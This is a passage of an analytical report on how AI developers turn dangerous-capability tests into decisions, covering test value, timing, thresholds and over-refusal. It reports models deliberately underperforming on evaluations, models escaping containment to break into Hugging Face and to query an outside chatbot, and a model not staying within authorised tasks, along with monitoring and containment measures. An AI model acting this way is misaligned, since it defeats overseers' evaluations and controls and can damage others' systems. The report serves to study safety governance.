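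Different evaluations of an AI model can be wrong for the same reason. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists several causes of misleadingly low scores, including models that refuse to attempt the tasks, poor prompts and tools, and deliberate underperformance. Any of these could affect both a multiple-choice benchmark and an expert's attempt to misuse the model. Tests could also raise false alarms together if their questions leaked into the training data, causing several benchmarks to overstate what the model can do.

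If half of test 2's misses came from refusals that would also make test 1 miss, test 1 would catch about 40% of the dangerous models that test 2 missed. Its added value for the safeguard would then fall from 0.113 to 0.035 per model. Testing a version of the model trained not to refuse might restore most of that value more cheaply than adding a third test with the same weakness.

The accuracy of each test on its own doesn't show how much their errors overlap. Testers have to run both on the same models, including some known to have the capability, and count how often both miss it. In staged testing, nobody finds out what the expensive test would have shown for models that the cheap one cleared. Testers should therefore occasionally run the expensive test on a few of those models, chosen at random.

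### Results that arrive too late

A test result that arrives after a decision is worth nothing for that decision. Test 1 is worth 0.23 for the delay decision and costs 0.10, so it isn't worth running for that decision if the chance of getting the result in time is below about 43%. A late result might still justify withdrawing the model, but that is a separate decision with a smaller benefit, since some of the harm may already have happened.

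The developer could hold the release until the result arrives, but if a two-month delay costs $10 million, each week of waiting costs about $1.15 million. Test 1 is worth $2.3 million for this decision, so waiting more than two weeks for it would cost more than it is worth. The Frontier Model Forum reports that automated benchmarks can take days, while tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings cause concern. The delay from a slow test could therefore easily cost more than the test is worth.

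Giving the model to a few trusted users in the meantime may reduce the losses from waiting, but it doesn't help with risks that exist before release. For example, someone could steal the weights during training. A test at the end of training would come too late to inform the decision about how well to protect them during training, even if it came long before launch.

### A model of late detection

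*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the testing of AI systems as they become steadily more dangerous. Danger is placed on a single scale from 0 to 10, and each test checks for a particular level of it. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. In the model, tests can miss a capability but never raise a false alarm, so the estimate can only err by being too low.

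If tests detect danger at a constant rate k along the scale, the chance that testers have not noticed a system d units past a threshold is

$$e^{-kd}.$$

The estimate is then about 1/k units too low on average. In the simulations, the threshold was at 5 and danger rose by one unit per time step. The strong programme had four times the detection rate of the weak one.

| Testing programme | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected |
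|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | close to 0 | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above it | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above it | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The 1.27 looks better than the 1.5 only because it leaves out the 40% of cases in which testers never notice.

Bova and colleagues identify two ways testing can fail. Testers may increasingly underestimate the danger as systems improve, or they may be late to detect that a system has crossed a threshold. Late detection is a particular problem when most tests cover levels below the threshold and few cover levels above it. Putting almost all the tests above level 6 also fails, because testers then badly underestimate the danger as systems approach the threshold and have little time to prepare.

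The paper attributes these failures mainly to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between AI companies. If danger rises slowly and then suddenly, testers who extrapolate from the slow period will build the wrong tests. Competition reduces the time and money available for testing, especially for the hardest tests. In one simulation, early spending on tests kept the estimates accurate for a while, but just past the threshold the estimates became far too low. People watching the earlier results could have concluded that they understood the danger well.

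These results come from simulations with illustrative numbers. Bova and colleagues did not fit the model to real evaluations because they found it hard to infer detection rates from published results. The model also assumes no false alarms, so more testing always improves the estimate, and the model can't show when another test would cause more needless delays than it was worth. The advice to divide a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests well above it seems sensible, but the right division would depend on the costs of both errors.

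### When findings come faster than repairs

Even an early and accurate result has no value if nobody can act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper of October 2026, illustrates this with an agent that has two suspected faults. Exactly one is real and would cost 10 if left unrepaired, and each repair costs 1. If engineers have time for one repair, guessing which fault is real gains 4 on average and knowing gains 9, so the test is worth 5. If they have time for both, repairing both without the test gains 8, so the test is worth only 1. If they have no time for either, the test is worth nothing.

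The paper's field study followed an AI agent that interviews job applicants for micro1, a recruitment firm. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Findings came every fortnight, but production changed only three times, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. After the April change, the estimated rate of critical failures, such as lost data or audio out of sync with the video, rose to a peak of 6.3% in May. By August it had fallen to 2.5%.

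The paper suggests that repairs were the bottleneck, and interprets the rise in failures as a problem that had been found but not yet repaired. But the failure rate started to fall about two months before the next recorded change to the production system, so a recorded repair can't explain the start of the improvement. The firm may have made an unrecorded change, or the applicants may have changed.

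The design can't show how much the evaluations improved the agent, because the firm evaluated the whole deployment and had nothing to compare it with. It also can't distinguish a shortage of repairs from a policy of bundling them into a few releases. No entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding. Code changes were no more common in the week after a finding than expected by chance, but this check had only a 37% chance of detecting a real link. To measure the evaluations' effect, a firm would have to record which finding led to each repair and deliberately vary how much it tested.

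### When to stop, wait or test again

The range of base rates in which a test is useful also shows when to stop testing. For the delay, test 1 is useful at base rates between 3.0% and 52.9%. If test 2 clears a model, the probability falls to 0.4% and the developer should release the model without running test 1. If test 2 flags it, the probability is 18% and test 1 is worth running. Two positives raise the probability to 64%, and the developer should stop testing and delay. This applies the idea of stopping a series of trials early to whole tests.

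A developer who considers only the next test can stop testing too soon. At a base rate of 10%, a positive result on either test alone would not justify cancelling a model, but positives on both would, and together the tests are worth 0.03 for that decision. The developer should stop testing only when no affordable series of tests could change the decision.

Waiting makes sense if useful evidence will arrive soon enough to be worth more than what is lost by delaying. Otherwise the developer should act on the current probability. If the action is reversible, the developer can still change course when the evidence arrives.

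Results also become out of date. A model may gain abilities from further training or new tools, and people may find better ways to use one whose weights haven't changed. For regular monitoring, *Reliability of AI Agents* derives an approximate interval between tests,

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}},$$

where c is the cost of one round of testing, q is how quickly uncertainty about the agent grows, and κ is the cost of that uncertainty. If testing costs four times as much, the interval should double. If the uncertainty grows four times as fast, it should halve.

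The paper didn't have the costs needed to calculate the interval for micro1. Instead, it estimated that after about five weeks without testing, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did after the largest production change. The margin of error for that estimate is one to 21 weeks. Much of the measured movement happened between recorded changes, so a firm that retested only after its own updates would have missed it.

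After changing a model, the developer can estimate the chance that the change gave it a dangerous capability and add that to the probability remaining after earlier tests. Suppose a model tested negative on both tests, leaving a 0.1% probability that it has the capability, and only test 1 is available for the new version.

| Chance that the change added the capability | Probability now | Safeguard | Delay of the new version |
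|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.12% | Leave it off without retesting | Release without retesting |
| 2% | 2.1% | Retest, and add it if positive | Release without retesting |
| 5% | 5.1% | Add it without retesting | Retest, and delay if positive |
| 60% | 60% | Add it without retesting | Delay without retesting |

In the second row, the developer should add the safeguard while waiting for the retest, because 2.1% is already above the 1% threshold. These verdicts leave out the cost of the retest, which would narrow the range in which retesting is worthwhile.

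A retest is comparable with the original only if testers measure the same thing in the same way. In the micro1 study, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the raw scores stopped improving, although the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. The firm could correct for the difference because one reviewer had scored every batch. Updating an AI system that grades other models can cause the same problem.

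Small changes can also add up. If each of four updates has a 1% chance of adding the capability, no single update would justify the delay of a retest, but together they raise the probability to about 4%, which is within test 1's useful range. The developer should consider the combined effect of all changes since the last test, including new tools released by other people.

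## How AI developers turn capability tests into decisions

The developer in the examples so far knew its base rate and cost ratio. Anthropic and OpenAI gave neither figure for the decisions described below, so outsiders can work out only which ratios would justify each decision.

### What the policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

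A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and compares the results with performance levels it chose in advance. Some of these evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. They resemble test 2, which misses few dangerous models but raises many false alarms. OpenAI also considers slower evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model. Screening with the automated evaluations makes sense if they do miss few dangerous models, but the framework gives no error rates.

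It does quantify severe harm, which includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but estimating B also requires other figures.

The framework's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline stops the threshold from rising each time a new model becomes the standard of comparison. But a model could cross the threshold by being far more helpful than the 2021 tools, yet be hardly more helpful than other models on sale today. Blocking its answers would then prevent little harm, so crossing the threshold is a poor guide to the size of B.

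Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and still promises additional security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A novel weapon could do more harm than a known one, which would justify acting on a smaller probability at CB-2.

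### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons such as pandemic viruses. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4's knowledge had improved so much that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", but it did not claim that the model could provide this level of help.

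Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests behind this decision and those of seven other developers. About 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations were automatically marked question benchmarks. AI models already had near-perfect scores on most public benchmarks of this kind. The main exception was a test of practical virology, where expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

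Epoch AI considers a low score on these benchmarks a good sign and a high score ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of the practical difficulty. None of the tests covered manual laboratory skill, and they barely covered access to a laboratory, if at all. Many sceptics consider these two things the main obstacles for an amateur.

The published details of another test are hard to interpret. Anthropic measured how much the model improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and set a fivefold improvement as the sign of significant additional risk. People with only the internet scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, so if the scale stopped at 100%, no model could have reached the threshold. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scale may have gone higher, but Anthropic didn't say whether it did.

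Despite these criticisms, Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards. Weak tests undermine a claim that the model is dangerous, but not a decision that would have been right without them. Suppose that 95% of the models that could help an amateur do well on the benchmarks, and so do 80% of those that couldn't. If the probability that a model could help was 10% before testing, a high score raises it to only 12%, and a low score reduces it to 2.7%. If the action threshold for the safeguards is 1%, the developer should add them in either case.

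In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology as a precaution. The Frontier Governance Framework describes a general practice of treating models as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI could not rule it out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI had announced stronger biological safeguards a month earlier, as its models approached High. By July it had probably already incurred much of the cost of developing them, and only the cost of applying them to ChatGPT agent should count towards C.

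### Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model has Critical capability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The evidence came from a few days of preliminary tests and from expert assessments.

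OpenAI isolated its testing environments more strictly, strengthened protection of the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed eleven days later and described some of the drawbacks. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that customers would wait longer for new agents.

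Astra was one reason for these measures, and an incident in July was the other. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the incident in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has not said how much of the later delay it would have accepted because of Astra alone.

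The model mainly responsible for the break-in was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical. A rating below Critical therefore doesn't rule out serious harm, and a developer that reserved strict containment for Critical models would have been unprepared.

The incident also shows that testing has its own risks. A 1% chance of causing $230 million of damage would cancel the $2.3 million that test 1 was worth for the delay. Anthropic has had incidents in its own evaluations, and Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access.

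In September OpenAI designated Astra Critical and restricted access to its strongest cyber capabilities. The August precaution therefore looks like a true positive, although OpenAI made both judgements. One correct alarm is also little evidence of how often such alarms would be false.

The table lists these decisions alongside a later one, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported the research delays and the cost of monitoring. The other costs are inferred from what each action does.

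| Decision | Evidence | Action | Cost if the action was needless | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Improving biological knowledge, with no clear way to rule out the risk | ASL-3 safeguards | Staff time, and refusals of harmless questions | Any weapons attack that the safeguards would have prevented |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No direct evidence, but no way to rule out High | Safeguards for High | Staff time, and refusals of harmless questions | Any weapons attack that the safeguards would have prevented |
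| Astra, August 2026 | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Stricter security and monitoring, with some work paused | Research delays and extra computing | A break-out during research, or theft of a powerful hacking tool |
| Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion that the model was Critical | Restricted access | Less help for people defending computer systems, and lost sales | Cyberattacks by a much wider group of users |
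| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Reported failures to stay within the authorised task | Release shelved, base model kept for training | Lost revenue, and lost benefits to users | Unauthorised actions on many customers' systems |

### "Cannot rule out" as a burden of proof

Under an ordinary burden of proof, a developer adds safeguards once the evidence shows that a model is dangerous. In the first three cases in the table, the developer added them because the evidence did not show that the model was safe. This standard treats a miss as worse than a needless safeguard, but how much worse depends on what "ruled out" means. No test can reduce the probability that a model is dangerous to zero, so the developer must have some higher probability in mind, whether or not it writes the number down. That probability is the action threshold, and each threshold implies a ratio between the costs of the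 two errors.

| Probability below which the developer considers the capability ruled out | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

Outsiders can use the same figures to judge a past decision. Someone who thinks Claude Opus 4 had a 5% chance of having the dangerous capability should agree with Anthropic if a miss was at least 19 times as bad as needless safeguards. At a 1% chance, a miss would have to be at least 99 times as bad. Anthropic's word "clearly" suggests a low probability, but one careful reader could take it to mean 5% and another 0.1%.

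This burden of proof works best when the action places little burden on the developer and is easy to undo. Anthropic called its decision on Claude Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional", which left it free to remove the safeguards if later evidence showed they were unnecessary. The same standard works less well for cancelling a model. If a developer cancelled every model with a 10% probability of having the capability because it could not rule the capability out, nine in ten cancellations would be needless.

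OpenAI applies a similar rule to individual training runs. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A very low threshold for pausing is easy to defend because a needless pause might waste some hours of work on one run, while a real breach could become another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

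Poor tests trigger the rule more often than good ones because they rule out less. This gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, since a better test could save it from paying for safeguards on a harmless model. It also gives the developer a reason to loosen its standard for "ruled out" when the safeguards would be expensive. Writing the probability that counts as "ruled out" into the policy before testing would make that loosening harder to hide.

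### When every new model triggers the rule

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported in December 2025 that the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability. Scores on practice hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

If every model triggers a rule, following it has the same result as acting on every model without a test. Acting on every model can be the best policy, as it was for the safeguard with test 1 at a base rate of 10%. As models improve, the base rate rises above the range in which a test for that threshold is useful for the decision. The developer can then spend the money on something else, such as testing whether the safeguards work.

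The rating has also stopped distinguishing between models. If every new model counts as High, the rating can't help anyone decide which models need more than the standard safeguards. The Critical rating still can, but only until developers can't rule it out for any new model either. Precaution would then be much more expensive. If a model costs $10 million a month to run, monitoring that adds 20% costs another $2 million a month. When the probability of a Critical capability is 10%, monitoring is worth its cost if it would prevent at least $20 million of harm a month from a model that has the capability. When the probability is 1%, it would have to prevent at least $200 million a month.

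The obvious remedy is a harder test, and OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a supply of harder questions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations.

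Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a test for danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity, and no cut-off would detect the change. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Developers would have to rely mainly on the other evaluations to detect particular dangers, though perplexity might help show when to run them.

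### How competitors change the costs

A safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In our example, the two-month delay costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of harm. If a rival's model already enabled half of that harm, the delay would prevent only $25 million, and the action threshold would rise from 20% to 40%.

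The reasoning is valid only if the rival's model is similar and as easy to obtain. It also becomes dangerous when several developers use it. Each can point to the others' models to argue that its own restraint would achieve little, and the harm then happens even though they could have prevented it together.

Anthropic's policy changed in a similar direction. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A developer without a lead gives up more by pausing and prevents less. Anthropic can still choose to slow down. According to TechCrunch coverage cited by InfoCom, the company says it delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and that the decision was unrelated to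 any safety incident.

OpenAI's December proposal is partly an attempt to change these costs. The company says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Common standards would reduce that disadvantage. The developer in the earlier example had an action threshold of 80%, because it bore $8 million of the cost of a delay but only $10 million of the harm from a miss. If half of that $8 million came from customers moving to rivals, and common standards prevented this, its threshold would fall to 40%, and a positive result on test 1 (47%) would lead it to delay the release.

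Sales that move to a rival are a loss to the developer but a gain to the rival, so they cost society little. By reducing that loss, a common standard would bring the developer's threshold closer to the public's. The proposal does not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would have, and a standard that rivals could ignore would not change the costs.

### Separate reviews for research, internal use and release

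OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 gives the details.

| Stage | Who or what the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
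| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | A large and varied public | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI relies on containment during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before staff can use a model outside containment, OpenAI requires tests of the model's alignment and of how easily it can be monitored. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Release requires further tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards and, for the most capable models, evaluations by outsiders.

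The order reflects what the model could damage at each stage. A tendency to ignore restrictions matters less in a sealed environment than in one where the model can alter OpenAI's own software. That argument holds only if the environment stays sealed. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours.

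Detection was fast, and staff spent the rest of the time deciding what to do. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alarm, they exceeded it by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone still has to give that instruction. More importantly, research work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This will interrupt some harmless work, but interrupting one job does much less harm than another break-in would.

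After the incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report from IT之家, puts the pause at 11 days and notes that OpenAI admitted its safety measures slow releases. The pause gave OpenAI time to investigate the cause of the incident and add two independent barriers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, recommends another gate, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. Unlike a review before release, a gate at this point can prevent harm during training.

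The Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra, also from September, describes two different decisions based on the same results. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks. OpenAI shelved the release planned for October but reportedly kept the base model for further training. Shelving the release is right if the expected harm from unauthorised actions on customers' systems exceeds the value of releasing earlier. Discarding the base model would have required much stronger evidence, since further training might correct the fault at a fraction of the cost of starting again, but keeping it is safe only if the containment holds.

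### Refusing harmless requests

Many safeguards work by refusing requests, so much of the harm from a needless safeguard falls on people who wanted something harmless. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers tests of how a model responds to requests, rather than tests of what it is capable of. Anthropic uses the results to help decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add, and what to work on next.

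Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would do well on a test of refusal rates but would not give people the sympathy and directions to human help they need.

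A filter can err on any request, either by letting a harmful one through (a miss) or by refusing a harmless one (a false positive). Harmful requests are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many needless refusals. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, or about 53 needless refusals for each justified one. The filter is worth having only if letting a harmful request through is more than about 53 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% without missing more harmful requests would lower that ratio to about 11.

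If the model can't help an attacker, blocking the 95 harmful requests prevents no harm, and the 5,000 refusals are a pure loss. A developer can measure that part of C directly, and could have done so before deciding on safeguards for a model like Claude Opus 4.

A model can help with part of a request instead of fully complying or refusing. Anthropic advises models to help with legitimate questions about biology or cybersecurity while withholding operational details that could enable harm. Explaining how to protect a network but not how to attack one may avoid most of the harm from both wrongly refusing and wrongly helping. Developers can also check who is asking. OpenAI gives vetted security specialists and life scientists access to stronger capabilities through special programmes. Harmful requests should be rarer among these users, so a model should need much stronger evidence of bad intent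 before refusing the same question from one of them.

Testing only one message at a time can hide both harmful answers and needless refusals. Anthropic points out that people often extract harmful information gradually, and it recommends simulated conversations in which a model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. If a model had an independent 1% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail about 5% of five-turn conversations and 18% of 20-turn ones, so evaluators should compare models only on conversations of similar length. They should also count a needless refusal at any point as a failure, because otherwise longer tests will increasingly favour the model that refuses most.

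Someone also has to decide which requests are harmless. Anthropic's guidance for grant applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, asks them to define pass and fail precisely and to count both harm and excessive refusal as failures. Evaluators often leave the marking to another AI model, which may pass a response with dangerous instructions because it also contains a warning. Anthropic therefore recommends checking the model's marks against those of human experts. The check should include refusals, because a marker that treats every refusal as safe would make an overcautious model look better than it is.

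## Choosing between one capability threshold and a separate one for each decision

Anthropic's policy attaches both security and deployment safeguards to its capability thresholds, so one finding can trigger several actions. The alternative is to give each action its own threshold. A developer can do this by defining a different capability for each action, or by keeping one definition, such as "helps a novice make a known biological weapon", and varying how probable the capability must be before it takes each action. On a scored test, the second method means using several cut-off scores for one capability threshold.

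### The case for separate thresholds

Suppose a developer uses test 1 for four decisions about a model, at a base rate of 10%. The table gives costs in dollars for the earlier examples and adds a decision about securing the weights. All the costs are assumptions. The last column shows what the test is worth if the developer uses the best single cut-off for these costs, 57 points, for all four decisions.

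| Action | C | B | Action threshold | Best cut-off | Worth at its own cut-off | Worth at 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter | $0.1m | $9.9m | 1% | 39 | $0.03m | −$0.25m |
| Secure the weights | $2m | $38m | 5% | 47 | $1.07m | $0.42m |
| Delay the release | $10m | $40m | 20% | 54 | $2.34m | $2.24m |
| Stop training | $50m | $50m | 50% | 61 | $1.74m | $1.36m |

The test is worth $5.2 million per model with separate cut-offs and $3.8 million with the common one, a loss of 27%. The two expensive actions account for most of the total, so the common cut-off is close to right for them but much too high for the cheap ones. Under the common cut-off, the developer would leave the filter off a third of dangerous models. Lowering it to 39 points would suit the filter, but stopping training at that score would lose about $19 million per model.

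Sometimes the definition of the capability should differ too. A filter mostly protects against ordinary customers, while security for the weights protects against people skilled enough to steal them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises company thresholds for leaving unclear whether the user is a novice or an expert. If a threshold covers only help to novices, a model could fall below it and still be very useful to the experts most likely to steal it.

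Thresholds also tend to be reused for new decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing policies specify what developers must do as capability rises, but little about who may use the resulting systems. It suggests that the same thresholds and evaluations could be used to decide which users get access. Reusing the evaluations would save money. Reusing the thresholds would be right only if wrongly refusing a user and wrongly admitting one were as harmful, relative to each other, as the two kinds of error in the decision the thresholds were set for.

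### The case for a common threshold

The main worry about separate thresholds is that each one gives the developer more figures to adjust after an unwelcome result. Suppose a model scores 57 points, which means a 30% probability that it has the capability. The threshold for delaying the release is 20%, so the developer should delay. But if the developer decides that the delay would prevent $30 million of harm instead of $50 million, the threshold rises to 33% and the release can go ahead on time. Lowering the base rate from 10% to 5% would also allow the release, by reducing the probability to 17%. Either revision could be honest, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

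A threshold fixed in advance makes this harder. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) argues that even people who think dangerous capabilities are far off can accept a policy with such a threshold, because it requires no intervention if they are right. Painter, METR's policy director, has also seen these policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, since missing protections could one day delay new models. With up to 20 companies committed to publishing such policies, outsiders can compare the safety plans of very different firms.

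These comparisons are difficult to make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 25% for how well it quantified its thresholds, partly because the policy never specified how much help counts as "material uplift". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers also measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a steady rise in risk. If five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20%, together they multiply it by about 2.5, but each comparison shows only a 20% increase.

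Most of the case for a single threshold supports fixing thresholds before testing and defining them the same way in every company. A developer can do both with a separate threshold for each action, and can commit to four thresholds as firmly as to one. The one advantage that only a single threshold has is that outsiders have fewer figures to check.

### How fine a distinction the costs can support

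Separate thresholds are pointless if nobody knows the costs of errors well enough to tell the thresholds apart. On test 1's scale, making the cost ratio ten times larger lowers the best cut-off by about 11 points. If the developer knows the ratio only to within a factor of four, the best cut-off could be up to 6.5 points higher or lower than the developer's estimate.

Two decisions with action thresholds of 5% and 8% have cut-offs only 2.4 points apart, which is well within that error. Using the higher cut-off for both would reduce the test's value for the first decision by about 3%. The cut-offs for the filter and for stopping training are 22 points apart, and no plausible error in the costs would make them the same.

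This suggests using a few widely spaced thresholds. If the developer adds the filter to every model without testing, secures the weights above 47 points, and uses 59 points both for delaying and for stopping, it loses 7% of the value of four separate cut-offs, compared with 27% for a single cut-off. Errors in the scores would also make finer distinctions less reliable. Jiang and Yang found that processes close to the approval threshold, where the verdict is nearly a coin toss, were common in data covering 880 dimensions of manufactured parts.

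Developers could base thresholds on historical data instead of estimating how bad each kind of error would be. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does this for weapons. Of 387 past chemical plots, 55% led to the use of an agent and 3% caused at least 100 casualties, so the framework uses 55% and 3% as its thresholds for chemical weapons. A developer couldn't easily adjust these figures after a bad result. But how often past plots succeeded doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing the next one. A 3% chance of mass casualties could easily justify a filter and still be too low to justify stopping training.

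### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A more direct approach is to set a risk threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) defines as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents continued safe flight at most once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is only a stand-in for such a limit, because harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

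They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Suppose, for example, that a developer will accept one extra attack per thousand years from its model, and 20 groups attempt such an attack each year. If the model raises each group's chance of success by u, it causes 20u extra attacks a year and reaches the limit when u is 0.005 percentage points. If safeguards would stop nine in ten of those attacks, the limit with safeguards is 0.05 points. This one risk threshold therefore gives two capability thresholds. The developer should add safeguards at 0.005 points and withhold the model at 0.05 points, even with safeguards.

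Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. Capability thresholds can restrict harmless abilities, while a risk threshold concerns the harm that society cares about. Measuring cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, lets a developer divide its safety budget sensibly between them. Setting the acceptable level of risk beforehand also makes it harder to argue later that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

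Koessler and colleagues don't rely on risk thresholds alone because the risk estimates are so unreliable. If 200 groups attempt the attack instead of 20, both capability thresholds in the example fall tenfold. There are few past incidents to learn from, and developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about the attackers. Developers also have an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring and releasing a pathogen, so that no single assessor estimates the total. They think regulators should ideally set the limits, because companies don't bear all the harm.

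Anyone setting a risk threshold still has to compare the costs of errors. Koessler and colleagues list the balance between misses and false alarms among the judgements involved. Copying another industry's threshold wouldn't avoid that judgement, because the yearly probability that industries accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

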